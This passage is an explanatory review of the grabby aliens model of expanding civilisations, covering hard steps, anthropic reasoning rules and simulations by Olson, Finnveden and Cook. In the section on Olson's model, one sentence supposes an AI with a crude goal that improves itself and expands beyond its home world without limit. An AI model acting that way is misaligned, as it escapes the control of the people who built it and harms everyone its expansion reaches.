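- The chance that an expanding civilisation has started in a given region by time *t* grows as *tⁿ*.
- Its frontier moves outwards at a constant speed, the same for all such civilisations, until it meets another frontier.
- Its territory looks clearly different from untouched space and never reverts.
- No new expanding civilisation starts inside territory that somebody already holds.

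This leaves three unknowns: the power *n*, the speed of expansion, and a constant that sets how often civilisations start. Hanson and colleagues defend the assumption of steady expansion by analogy with species and cultures on Earth, which tend to spread into empty territory whenever some of their members can. Even if very few civilisations expand this way, those few end up with most of the space.

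Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, objects that the deadline replaces one puzzle with another. If it is strange that we are not among the many observers who might have evolved around small stars, it is just as strange that we are not among the inhabitants of expanding civilisations, who should vastly outnumber everyone else. To avoid this, Hanson and colleagues have to compare us only with other civilisations at their origin. Barta sees no good reason to exclude settlers from the comparison but include observers from small stars. The second puzzle would also disappear if the expanders were machines with no observers among them, though Barta finds that explanation unattractive.

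The objection is strong against treating humans as a random draw from all observers. It is weaker against a claim about when civilisations originate, because the power law predicts those dates and settling new worlds doesn't create new origins. But the result depends heavily on which comparison is chosen, and the model doesn't justify that choice.

### Estimating how often they start

Hanson and colleagues estimate the rate from humanity's own date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming an expanding civilisation within about ten million years, which is very soon on this timescale, so our place and time are roughly a random sample from the places and times where such civilisations start. Most of them would have started long before our date if the rate were much higher, and would start long after it if the rate were much lower. For powers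 of three or more, this determines the rate to within about a factor of two.

The estimate assumes that expanding civilisations exist and that an expansion could begin from the conditions that produced us. Our own descendants don't have to expand. If no civilisations expanded, we couldn't use the date we appeared to estimate how often expansions start.

### Why fast expanders are rarely seen before they arrive

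The estimate of how fast civilisations spread is based on the fact that we don't see any. Suppose a civilisation started two billion years ago and has spread at half the speed of light, ignoring the expansion of the universe. If it began within one billion light-years of us, its frontier would already have passed here and we would not have evolved. If it began between one and two billion light-years away, its light would have reached us but its frontier would not, so we should see it. If it began further away than that, we couldn't see it yet.

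If a civilisation began expanding 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light (0.5c), we could see it before it reached us only if it started within a thick shell around us. That shell contains seven-eighths of the space from which its light could have reached us. At 0.9c the frontier would already have covered 1.8 billion light-years, and the shell would contain only 27% of that space. At 0.99c it would contain 3%. These proportions are the same for every starting date. Most fast expanders near enough to see would therefore have prevented us from existing.

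According to Hanson and colleagues, a visible territory would usually look much larger in the sky than the full Moon, so astronomers could hardly have missed one that looked different from its surroundings. They find that expansion speeds below a third of the speed of light fit the empty sky very badly, and conclude that the real speed is probably above half the speed of light. A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, rebuilt the model with five hard steps and got similar results. In the rebuilt model, the typical new civilisation could see 20 others covering 17% of its sky if civilisations expand at a quarter of the speed of light, but only two covering 2% if they expand at half.

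Another reader objected that the high speed alone explained the empty sky, since any theory can explain it if its aliens travel almost as fast as their light. Hanson answered that the empty sky is an observation, and that he infers the speed from it. This is a fair answer for someone who already believes that expanding civilisations exist. But the sky would be just as empty if there were none, so the reason to believe in them has to come from how early we appeared in the universe's history.

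The speed estimate also fails if their territory looks much like ordinary space. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expansion must be conspicuous, and argues that observations then limit how densely such civilisations are spread through space, not how visible they are. Hanson and colleagues also consider the case where the territory differs only subtly from ordinary space. Frontiers could then be slower, and astronomers might find the borders of territories as long circular arcs across the sky.

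### What the model predicts

| Question | Estimate by Hanson and colleagues |
|---|---|
| How often do expanding civilisations start? | About once per million galaxies |
| How much of the universe do they hold now? | 40–50% |
| How much will each eventually hold? | 100,000 to 30 million galaxies |
| When would our descendants meet one? | In about 200 million to 2 billion years |

These figures include many small galaxies, at about seven times the density that Kipping uses. If the eventual territories were spheres, their radii would be very roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years. They would be irregular, though, because each stops growing where it meets its neighbours. Civilisations that start expanding early get the largest territories, and later ones fit into the gaps between them.

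The time until a meeting depends on the power *n* and the speed of expansion. With *n* = 6 and frontiers moving at half the speed of light, the middle half of civilisations first meet another between 0.5 and 2.2 billion years after they start. With *n* = 12 and three-quarters of the speed of light, the range is 0.2 to 0.9 billion years. A higher power brings the starting dates closer together, so more civilisations begin before any has taken much space.

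The 40–50% may look like a discovery about the universe, but it follows almost entirely from the assumption that we are typical. Let X again be the average number of frontiers that would have reached a given place, so that the share of space still free is exp(−X). Hanson and colleagues approximate the size of the universe as growing with the two-thirds power of time, and X then grows as *t* to the power *n* + 1. New civilisations can start only in the free share. Averaged over all the moments when they start, the filled fraction is

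f = 1 − 2^(−n/(n+1))

This gives 40% for *n* = 3, 45% for *n* = 6 and 47% for *n* = 12. These figures don't depend on the frontiers' speed or the overall rate, because if frontiers were slower, civilisations would have to be more common to set the same deadline, and the two effects cancel.

The average includes civilisations that can already see others when they start, and we can't. Those with an empty sky tend to be early, when less of the universe is filled. The same rules give their average as

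f = 1 − (1 + s³)^(−n/(n+1))

where *s* is the frontier's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. With six hard steps, the results are:

| Frontier speed | Civilisations that start under an empty sky | Average filled fraction when they start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25c | 3% | 1% |
| 0.5c | 17% | 10% |
| 0.75c | 48% | 26% |
| 0.9c | 76% | 37% |
| 0.99c | 97% | 44% |

The estimate that almost half of the universe is already occupied is therefore reasonable only if frontiers move at nearly the speed of light. At half that speed, our empty sky would mean that we are early even among expanding civilisations, and that about 90% of the universe is still unoccupied. The wait for a meeting would then probably be longer than the headline range suggests. Hanson and colleagues recognise that an empty sky suggests we are earlier in the order, but they don't account for this in their 40–50% estimate.

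The model also implies that expanding civilisations can be this common even if our Galaxy has never had another civilisation of any kind, as long as quiet civilisations don't outnumber expanding ones by more than about ten thousand to one.

### Olson's earlier model

The physicist S. Jay Olson had already worked out most of the geometry in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014). Olson noticed that civilisations spreading from random points would fill space as bubbles do in a phase transition, such as water turning to steam, and adapted the equations cosmologists already had for bubbles that form and grow in an expanding universe. Kipping's formula for the filled fraction is a simpler version of the same calculation.

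Olson's model is more detailed than Hanson's. It includes competition between fast expanding civilisations and slower but more common ones. It also models how the universe would change if they turned between 1% and 5% of its matter into radiation. It treats expansion as a coordinated project carried out by self-replicating probes, rather than as a population's search for room. Olson lists an accident as one possible cause, in which an AI with a crude goal improves itself and has no reason to stop at the edge of its home world, solar system or galaxy.

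The model also includes a delay between the arrival of the first probes and the moment when a region starts to look different. This delay can hide an expansion until its probes arrive. If probes set out at 0.9c from a billion light-years away, and each region took 200 million years to change visibly after they reached it, they would arrive here about 90 million years before the first visible sign of them. Hanson and colleagues leave this delay out. Including it would make an empty sky less surprising at moderately high expansion speeds, and so weaken their lower limit on the speed.

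Hanson and colleagues estimate the speed and the rate using two ideas they credit to Olson: that we see no large territories, and that our date is a typical one for an expansion to start. Their model differs from Olson's mainly in how the starting rate changes over time. They replaced his more complicated function with the power law from the hard-steps model. Olson's later paper, *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), fixed the shape of his function, leaving the model with two unknowns, the speed and the overall rate.

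Only the version with hard steps uses the date when we appeared as an argument that other civilisations are expanding. Olson's models work out what would follow if others were expanding. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), another of Olson's papers, therefore allows that such civilisations may be present but unobservable, or may not be present.

### Did evolution have to wait for luck, or for oxygen?

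Mills and colleagues dispute the basis of the grabby aliens model. Carter had dismissed the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could think of no reason why it should have taken so long here. Mills and colleagues think the obvious reason is that Earth could not have supported us for most of its history. According to Centauri Dreams, *Science Advances* published the final version of their paper in February 2025.

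Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and humans. The main evidence that these were improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. They offer other explanations for that. The first lineage to succeed may have occupied the available niche and kept later ones out. It may also have destroyed the conditions in which it arose, as life did when it filled the air with oxygen. Or the step may have happened several times, and all but one of the lineages died out without leaving a trace.

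A single-celled organism called *Paulinella* shows how easily a second origin of a trait could go unnoticed. Plants and algae photosynthesise using structures descended from bacteria that a host cell absorbed more than a billion years ago. *Paulinella* gained photosynthesis by absorbing a different bacterium about 100 million years ago, although biologists long thought such an event had happened only once. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised them as a separate origin.

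Oxygen could explain why humans appeared so late in Earth's history. The atmosphere had almost none for the first half of that history, which ruled out complex cells and animals. People need more than half of today's level to live permanently in a place, and fires need almost 90%. Earth has reliably had that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of its history. On this account, intelligence evolved fairly quickly once there was enough oxygen.

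Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Low oxygen explains why humans could not have evolved earlier, but it doesn't show whether planets usually gain enough oxygen in time. They acknowledge that if planets usually don't, oxygenation is a geological hard step. It is also uncertain how closely evolution followed the rise in oxygen. By some estimates, there was enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils.

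Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, on Overcoming Bias. He accepts that any one of these steps might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but argues that this doesn't explain the pattern in their timing. The steps are spaced fairly evenly, and the gaps are similar in length to the time Earth has left. Hard steps would produce this pattern, but unrelated environmental changes would produce it only by coincidence.

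The even spacing is weaker evidence than it looks. By Mills and colleagues' count, the gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. Hard steps make the gaps equal on average over many planets, but the gaps should be uneven on any one planet. Five hard steps create six gaps, and the longest should average about fifteen times the shortest, so Earth's timetable is more regular than the theory predicts. Some of the regularity may come from how people chose the candidates, since Hanson and others had proposed even spacing as a way to recognise a hard step. The short time Earth has left is better evidence, although it is only one number, because nobody chose it.

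Hanson's other reply is harder to answer. If there were no hard steps behind us, and Earth-like planets usually produced technology once they were old enough, almost all of the Great Filter would have to lie ahead. Mills and colleagues don't explain what that later filter might be. They could still be right about the past, because large-scale expansion might be impossible, but their more hopeful view of evolution is bad news for anyone who wants to expand.

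Telescopes may eventually help to show which steps towards intelligent life, if any, are hard. If the origin of life is a hard step, few Earth-like planets should have atmospheric gases that suggest life. If the hard step is photosynthesis, many planets should resemble the early Earth, with life but no oxygen. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had, with the oxygen-rich ones on older planets. Finding many oxygen-rich planets would still leave the later steps untested, because an atmosphere like ours doesn't show whether a planet has animals or a civilisation.

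### What survives without hard steps

If Mills and colleagues are right, our early date is no longer a puzzle. Suppose evolution takes about five billion years on any suitable planet. Civilisations then appear about five billion years after their stars form, and a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has no special advantage. Since star formation peaked long ago, it isn't odd that we are here now. We would not need a deadline to explain our date, so we would lose the main reason to think that anyone is about to impose one.

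Hanson and colleagues find that even with only two hard steps, more than 90% of civilisations should appear after today if some planets last much longer than 20 billion years. We could still look early even if several apparent hard steps were really waits for oxygen and only one or two depended on luck, provided that life does well around small stars.

The geometry doesn't depend on how evolution works. Kipping thinks that criticism of hard steps has reduced the impact of the grabby aliens model. He assumes a constant spawn rate, which corresponds to *n* = 1 in the formulas above, and still finds that expanding civilisations would fill most of the universe by now even if launches were very rare. If expanding civilisations exist and we are a typical starting point for one, a constant rate lowers the average filled fraction from 45% to 29%, or less if the frontiers are so slow that our empty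 sky implies we are unusually early. The case for high speed is also weaker, because at half the speed of light about 35% of starting civilisations would have an empty sky, compared with 17% under six hard steps.

Without the argument from our date, however, the spawn rate could be far lower than any of these estimates. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes leaving now at 0.99c could reach 4.1 billion galaxies. Two civilisations that both set out now at that speed could meet if they began up to twice as far apart as either could travel, and a sphere with that larger radius contains about 33 billion galaxies. If expansions begin in far fewer than one in 33 billion galaxies, our descendants could settle everything they can reach without meeting another expanding civilisation.

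## What does our own existence tell us about how many others there are?

Estimates of how often civilisations begin to expand vary enormously, partly because we know too little about biology and partly because people disagree about whether the technological civilisation on Earth is a reason to expect others. They disagree because we could not have observed that no such civilisation arose here.

### Why we might well be alone

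*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) takes Earth as given and draws no special conclusion from our existence. It argues that the paradox arises because people multiply best guesses without accounting for how uncertain each guess is.

Suppose nine things have to go right for a star to produce a civilisation, and the chance of each lies between 0 and 20%. If we use the middle value of 10% for all nine, each star has one chance in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. But if each of the nine chances could lie anywhere in its range, several may be low, and then the product is tiny. Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine values at random many times and got an empty galaxy in 21% of cases. The average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy, because a few very crowded cases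 offset many sparse ones.

Sandberg and colleagues then gave each factor in the Drake equation its own range. Most ranges span one to three factors of ten, but the range for the lifetime of a civilisation spans eight. The origin of life is far more uncertain, because the chance that a molecule assembles by luck falls exponentially with its size. RNA, for example, has four kinds of building block, so if the first self-copying molecule needed one particular sequence, every extra hundred blocks would make it about 10⁶⁰ times less likely. They therefore used a bell curve for the logarithm of the rate at which life starts, centred on one start per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 factors of ten.

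With these ranges, the average number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy is 27 million, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The 38% comes almost entirely from uncertainty about how often life starts. If life started on every suitable planet, the middle values of the other factors would give about 3,000 civilisations per galaxy. For us to be alone among some ten billion galaxies, life would have to start on fewer than about one in 30 trillion suitable planets, and the bell curve gives this a 39% probability.

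Sandberg and colleagues also tried a method that relies less on their own judgement. They randomly recombined the values that other researchers had published for each factor. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

All these figures describe what we should have expected before looking at the sky. Radio searches of nearby stars raise them by only a few percentage points. The absence of settlers raises them much more. If nobody has ever permanently settled our part of the Galaxy, the chance that we are alone rises to 99.6% for the Galaxy and 85% for the observable universe.

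One can reasonably object that the most striking result comes from a single very wide bell curve. If we instead give the origin of life a range based on published estimates, as Sandberg and colleagues did for the chance that intelligence evolves, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy stays at about 50%, but the chance that we are alone in the observable universe drops to 0.004%. If life starts on at least one suitable planet in a hundred, and the other ranges are slightly more generous, the two figures are 6% and practically zero. The method is also biased towards low estimates, because a fraction can't exceed one but can be as small as we like, so extra uncertainty mostly adds very low values. Discovering a new possible route to life should raise our estimate of how likely life is, but if we respond only by widening the range, the estimate falls.

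The case for a narrower range relies mainly on how early life began on Earth. That is weak evidence if intelligence requires several hard steps, because the first step must then happen early on any planet that produces intelligent life. Even if the 38% is much too high, a 10% chance that life is extremely rare would be enough to make a silent universe unsurprising. We would need to know roughly how life began to rule that out, and nobody knows this.

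### Three ways to reason from the fact that we exist

Suppose a region is so large that it contains at least one civilisation like ours, however unlikely such civilisations are. One hypothesis is that civilisations are rare and the region contains exactly one at our stage. The other is that they are common and it contains 1,000, too far apart to see one another. Before taking our existence into account, we think the two hypotheses are equally likely.

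Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers in your reference class who actually exist. The reference class is the group you count yourself among, here civilisations at our stage. Whichever hypothesis is true, every civilisation in this class sees an empty sky, as we do, so our observation fits both hypotheses equally well and the odds stay even.

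Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all possible observers, which favours hypotheses with more observers like you. The hypothesis that civilisations are common has 1,000 places where we might have found ourselves, and the other has one, so the chance that civilisations are common rises to 1,000 in 1,001, or 99.9%.

Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) leaves the probability at 50% but changes how we should act. If 1,000 civilisations are in exactly our position and reason exactly as we do, they will all make the same choice, so we should count the effects of all 1,000. Suppose we can fund one of two projects. The first does 10 units of good, but only if civilisations are rare, and the second does 1 unit, but only if they are common. Under ADT the first is worth 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5 units and the second 0.5 × 1,000 × 1 = 500.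 Someone who uses SIA and counts only their own effects gets about 0.01 and 1, which is the same ratio of 1 to 100. If they use SSA instead, they get 5 and 0.5, and pick the first project.

The rules diverge further if some civilisations can see others. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 civilisations in the crowded case can see neighbours. A random member of the SSA reference class is then ten times as likely to see an empty sky if civilisations are rare. But the crowded case still has 100 civilisations that see an empty sky, as we do, while the rare case has one.

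| Rule | Chance that civilisations are common, if all see an empty sky | The same, if 900 of the 1,000 see others |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 50% | 9% |
| SIA | 99.9% | 99% |
| ADT | 50%, but our choice counts 1,000 times | 50%, but our choice counts 100 times |

The 9% depends on which civilisations we include in the reference class. If we include only those that see an empty sky, SSA gives 50% again, and SSA doesn't determine which class is right.

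SSA also leads to the doomsday argument. About 100 billion people have lived so far. If the final total is 200 billion, half of all people are among the first 100 billion, but if it is 200 trillion, only one in 2,000 is. Under SSA, our early place is strong evidence that humanity will end soon. SIA cancels this evidence, because the longer history contains a thousand times as many people we might have been. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA has to accept the doomsday argument, along with some stranger conclusions.

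The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher, who bets on whichever theory has the most observers and keeps betting on it even as experimental evidence against it grows. ADT avoids claiming this kind of knowledge, but it leads to the same decisions as SIA only for people who value the total good done by all their copies. People who care about the average wellbeing of everyone who exists would decide differently. No rule is generally accepted, and none of the three works well in an infinite universe, so most calculations assume a very large but finite one.

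### What SIA implies about expanding civilisations

On its own, the self-indication assumption (SIA) favours as many civilisations as possible. But if expanding civilisations were very common, one of them would have taken Earth before we evolved. Together, these two considerations leave a fairly narrow range of estimates for how common they are.

Let X again be the average number of frontiers that would have reached a given place by now, so that the share of places still free is exp(−X). If civilisations like ours and expansions become more common together, the number of civilisations that find themselves in our position is proportional to

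X × exp(−X)

This weight is largest at X = 1. If expansions are a hundred times rarer than that, the weight is 37 times smaller, and if they are ten times more common, it is about 800 times smaller. Kipping derives this weighting in his model of launches and notes that its peak corresponds to a filled fraction of 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. He offers it as a heuristic. The peak marks the most favoured launch rate, but that doesn't mean the universe is probably about 63% full. If every order of magnitude of the launch rate was equally likely to begin with, the weighting makes every filled fraction from 0 to 100% equally likely, with an average of 50%.

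Kipping also argues that SIA tacitly supports the existence of expanding civilisations. Without them, SIA would lead us to expect a crowded universe, but we see a silent one. However, the searches made so far might not have detected quiet civilisations even if the universe were crowded with them, which weakens the argument.

### How much would be left for travellers from Earth?

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, asked what SIA implies for probes that leave Earth about now. In his main case, probes from every civilisation travel at 80% of the speed of light. The expansion of the universe gradually slows them relative to nearby galaxies, so they stop every 300 million years to regain speed. The unknown quantity is *f*, the fraction of Earth-like planets that eventually produce a civilisation able to spread between galaxies. It is the product of the chances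 that life starts, that it leads to a civilisation, and that the civilisation expands. Finnveden used ranges for the first two that are close to those of Sandberg and colleagues, but with a lower typical chance that life starts. He assumed that at least one civilisation in a hundred expands.

The calculation has three steps:

1. Finnveden estimated how many planets could have sent probes that would have reached our Galaxy by now. This depends on when planets formed, how far away they are, and how long civilisations take to appear, for which he assumed 4.55 billion years on average, give or take a billion. If there are *n* such planets, the chance that none of them sent anyone is about exp(−*nf*). This eliminates high values of *f* and leaves low ones almost unchanged.
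2. He then applied SIA by multiplying the probability of each case by the chance that a planet produces a civilisation like ours. This pushes *f* back up, almost to the highest value that doesn't make an untouched Galaxy too surprising.
3. Finally, he simulated the spread of civilisations through a sphere containing about 400 billion galaxies, which he represented by 100,000 random points. Each run started at the Big Bang and ended some 60 billion years after it. He compared the time when others reached each point with the time when probes from Earth would get there.

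At the middle estimate of *f*, Earth's probes arrive first in only 0.5% of the space they can reach. Expansions may be rarer than that, in which case the share is much larger, and the average over all values of *f* is 5%. On average, then, other civilisations will already hold 95% of the reachable universe when Earth's probes arrive. This is consistent with a universe that is only half full today, because the probes need billions of years to reach most of their targets and other civilisations keep expanding in the meantime.

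Other civilisations would eventually have reached most of the remaining 5% too. The simulation reported in the body of Finnveden's post puts this share at 64%, although the post's opening summary gives around 70%. The other 36%, which is less than 2% of everything Earth's probes could reach, would stay empty without us.

The speed of the probes makes no difference as long as they can keep regaining it. If probes are faster, they could have reached us from more planets and didn't, so expansions must be rarer. But each expansion also covers more space, and the two effects cancel exactly. Timing matters more. If habitable planets formed early and civilisations develop quickly, others would otherwise eventually claim 49% of the space that Earth's probes reach first. If planets formed late and civilisations take longer, the figure is 81%. In a comment on the post, a co-author of the philosopher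 Nick Bostrom accepted that the estimate of how common expanding civilisations are is right to within a few orders of magnitude, but doubted the specific numbers.

Finnveden assumed that expansion is practically possible, so his 95% is an estimate of what travellers would find if intergalactic travel works and a reasonable share of civilisations attempt it.

### What an empty sky would change

Finnveden updated only on the fact that nobody has reached us. Olson's *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* adds what we might see from a distance. If frontiers move at a fraction *s* of the speed of light, SIA gives a chance of

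1 − s³

that at least one expanding civilisation is visible somewhere in the sky. This is also the share of space from which a civilisation's light could have reached us but its frontier could not. Almost everything else about the universe drops out of the result, including when planets formed and how wide a range of launch rates we began with. At half the speed of light, the chance of seeing someone is 88%, and the expected number of visible civilisations is seven.

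Suppose that astronomers then survey the whole sky to great distances and find none. The estimated launch rate falls by a factor of s³, which is eightfold at half the speed of light. Averaged over the rates that remain plausible, the filled fraction today is s³/(1 + s³), and the fraction of the universe that nobody ever reaches is

1 / (1 + 164s³)

The figure of 164 comes from Olson's model of how many more frontiers will reach a typical place over the whole future than have reached it so far.

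| Frontier speed | Chance that someone is visible, before the survey | Filled today, if the survey finds nobody | Never filled, if the survey finds nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 99.9% | 0.1% | 86% |
| 0.25c | 98% | 2% | 28% |
| 0.5c | 88% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.8c | 49% | 34% | 1% |
| 0.99c | 3% | 49% | 0.6% |

Without a survey, the average share of the universe that nobody ever reaches is 0.6% at any expansion speed. Seeing an empty sky would therefore teach us a lot about slow expansions but almost nothing about fast ones. Even if civilisations expand at half the speed of light, someone who accepts SIA should still expect them to fill 95% of the universe eventually. No search for waste heat has come close to the survey that Olson imagines. But if Hanson and colleagues are right that astronomers could hardly have missed a visible territory, we have in effect already done that survey, and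 the last two columns describe our situation.

Olson lists several advantages of SIA over the SSA methods of his earlier papers. It needs no reference class, and estimating the present launch rate with it requires no guess about how many civilisations will arise around small stars trillions of years from now. It also avoids an odd result of the SSA method, in which harsher conditions in the early universe can make us more likely to see other civilisations today. But Olson calls SIA the weakest link in his argument, and he regards the strength of its conclusion as a reason for suspicion. Someone whose initial uncertainty about the launch rate spans more than a hundred orders of magnitude can use SIA to reduce it to about three, without any telescope observations.

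### The same evidence under different rules

The most thorough comparison of the three rules is by Cook (2022), in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. Cook kept the expanding spheres of the grabby aliens model but treated eight of its inputs as uncertain, including the number of hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, the speed of expansion, and the share of civilisations that expand. He then updated on the date when we appeared, the age and remaining lifetime of Earth, and the absence of any visible territory. These are the resulting chances that the observable universe contains no expanding civilisations, for three starting views of how many hard steps evolution needs:

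| Rule | Few hard steps | Middle view | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ADT, for someone who adds up all the good done | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSA, counting only civilisations at our stage | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, counting settlers too | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| ADT, for someone who cares about the average | 70% | 89% | 94% |

(The ADT rows show how much weight each possibility should have in decisions, and aren't probabilities.)

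Under SIA, we should be almost certain that there are many expanding civilisations in the reachable universe. Under SSA with civilisations at our stage as the reference class, we should be about 85% confident that there are none in the whole observable universe. We should be at least that confident that there are none in the reachable universe, which has only about 4.5% of the volume.

SSA leads to this result because, if planets around small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for advanced life, no deadline is needed to explain our date. Cook's starting assumptions give that possibility considerable weight. When he considered only cases where some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, and spread probability evenly over wide ranges for all the inputs, the SSA chance that we are alone fell to 59%. It fell to 40% when he used only the fact that we aren't inside anyone's territory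 and ignored the fact that we see no other civilisations.

SSA can be presumptuous too. In another test, Cook began with only a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years. The SSA update raised this to 55%, without any new evidence about planets. Anyone who rejects SIA because it draws confident conclusions about astronomy without observations has the same reason to distrust SSA.

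Cook also argues that Hanson and colleagues use our date inconsistently. They infer several hard steps by treating us as typical of civilisations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, but they infer a deadline by treating us as typical of all civilisations, including those on long-lived planets. If we use the wider group both times, our presence on a short-lived planet counts against there being both many hard steps and long-lived planets, because nearly all civilisations would then be on the long-lived ones. Yet we look early only if both conditions hold. This is a serious problem for inferring a deadline from our date, though it doesn't affect the geometry of expansion.

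Out of a million simulated worlds, the same one fits our observations best under both SIA and SSA. That world has five hard steps, and 2.5% of its civilisations at our stage go on to expand, at 80% of the speed of light. A volume the size of the observable universe produces about 280,000 civilisations at our stage and 7,000 expansions, which together occupy 22% of that volume today. The first would probably become visible from Earth in about 1.5 billion years. SSA still favours our being alone, because a great many empty worlds each fit the evidence fairly well.

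Other assumptions change the answer just as much. *Where is everybody?* (October 2026), an analysis by Anthropic's AI model Claude, estimates a 73% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way, with nobody on the way from another galaxy, if we treat our existence as no evidence of how many others there are. The chance is 54% if we reason as if we were picked at random from all civilisations, and under 1% if we give more weight to universes with more civilisations like ours.

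### Does SIA put the Great Filter ahead of us?

Silence limits the product of two probabilities: *a*, that a star system gets as far as we have, and *b*, that a civilisation like ours goes on to expand. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that *a* is probably the small one. When they updated their estimates on the absence of settlers, the median fraction of planets where life starts fell by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the median lifetime of civilisations barely changed. The update mostly affects the most uncertain factor, the start of life, which is in our past. They therefore think the silence gives little reason to fear for humanity's future.

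Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, used SIA to reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose exactly one civilisation in some large region expands. If the filter is early, only one civilisation gets as far as we have, and it expands. If the filter is late, a million get this far and all but one fail. If we start by treating the two cases as equally likely, our chance of expanding is about 50%. But the late filter has a million times as many civilisations in our position, so SIA makes it a million times more likely than the early one, and our chance drops to about two in a million.

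Grace's thesis from the same year, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, compared SIA with SSA and one other principle. SIA reliably implied that people underestimate the risk of extinction, while the result under SSA depended on the details. Hanson, who had earlier argued for SIA, accepted in *Very Bad News* that it implies doom if there is a Great Filter.

*SIA won't doom you* objects that the result depends entirely on the probabilities we start with, and that SIA alone implies nothing about the future. The second point is correct. SIA raises *a*, but *b* falls only once we account for the silence. If the silence has some other explanation, such as expanding civilisations being common but hard to see, a large *a* is no threat to us. Grace's argument also doesn't require anyone to die, since *b* is just as low if civilisations stay at home.

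*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* argues instead that SIA gives even more support to the idea that we live in a simulation run by a civilisation that has already expanded, because such a civilisation could create vast numbers of observers like us. Using an estimate by Bostrom, Cook calculates that a civilisation controlling our local supercluster of galaxies could simulate as many people as ever lived before its expansion by using a hundred-million-billionth of its resources for one second. If we are in such a simulation, our empty sky may be part of the program and is poor evidence about the universe outside.

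Grace's argument seems to clash with the finding that SIA makes other expanding civilisations almost certain. The difference comes from how small *b*, the share of civilisations at our stage that expand, can be. Finnveden and Cook both assume it is at least 1%. There can then be at most a hundred civilisations at our stage for every one that expands, so SIA can increase their number only by making expansions more common too. Without that limit, SIA favours worlds where civilisations are everywhere and practically none ever leave home, because almost no expanding civilisations are then around to stop ones like ours from arising. Finnveden acknowledges this but sets those worlds aside because our choices could have little effect on the distant future in them. That is a good reason when deciding what to do, but not when predicting what is out there. If we accept SIA and take seriously the possibility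 that expansion almost always fails, the few civilisations that do expand should expect to find a great many worlds where a civilisation stayed at home or died, and hardly any rivals.

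## How many worlds with only simple life would it find?

A traveller needs much less luck to find simple life than to find a civilisation. Life only has to start on a habitable planet and still be there when the frontier arrives:

living worlds = habitable planets × share where life starts × share where it is still alive

Intelligence and technology also have to develop before a civilisation can exist, and the civilisation then has to last. If several hard steps follow the origin of life, almost all worlds with life have only simple life.

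Suppose an expanding civilisation occupies a million galaxies, which is within the range Hanson and colleagues predict, and that these average 100 million stars each. That average is cautious, since the Milky Way has at least 100 billion. If one star in a hundred has a habitable planet, the territory contains a trillion habitable planets. If life starts on just one in a million of these, and lasts, the civilisation would find about a million living worlds. If life starts on only one in a trillion, the expected number is one, and the chance of finding at least one is still 63%.

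| Territory | Habitable planets | Living worlds if life starts on one planet in a million | Expected number falls to one if life starts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 1 billion | 1,000 | one planet in a billion |
| A million small galaxies | 1 trillion | 1 million | one in a trillion |
| 4.1 billion small galaxies, the most that Armstrong and Sandberg's probes could reach | 4.1 quadrillion | 4.1 billion | one in 4.1 quadrillion |

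By contrast, if one living world in a million ever produced a civilisation, the million galaxies in the middle row would have had about one civilisation in their whole history, and it might no longer exist.

There may be more habitable planets than this. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (Turchin, 2020) uses an estimate of ten billion in our Galaxy, and *Other Earths, Gaian bottlenecks and Darwinized Gaias* (Cowing, 2025) gives tens of billions. The number depends largely on whether planets around small stars can support life. Small stars are more common, yet we live around a larger one, which is weak evidence that planets around small ones can't. But *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) points out that this evidence concerns where observers live. Small stars could still have plenty of planets with microbes. A factor of ten or a hundred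 in the number of habitable planets is small compared with our uncertainty about how often life starts.

### Life that starts but doesn't last

*The Case for a Gaian Bottleneck* (Chopra and Lineweaver, 2016) argues that life usually dies out soon after it starts, because the climate of a young rocky planet is unstable. If the planet warms, more water evaporates and the vapour traps more heat. Ultraviolet light then splits the vapour, hydrogen escapes into space, and the planet dries out, as Venus did. If the planet cools, ice spreads and reflects more sunlight, which cools the planet further.

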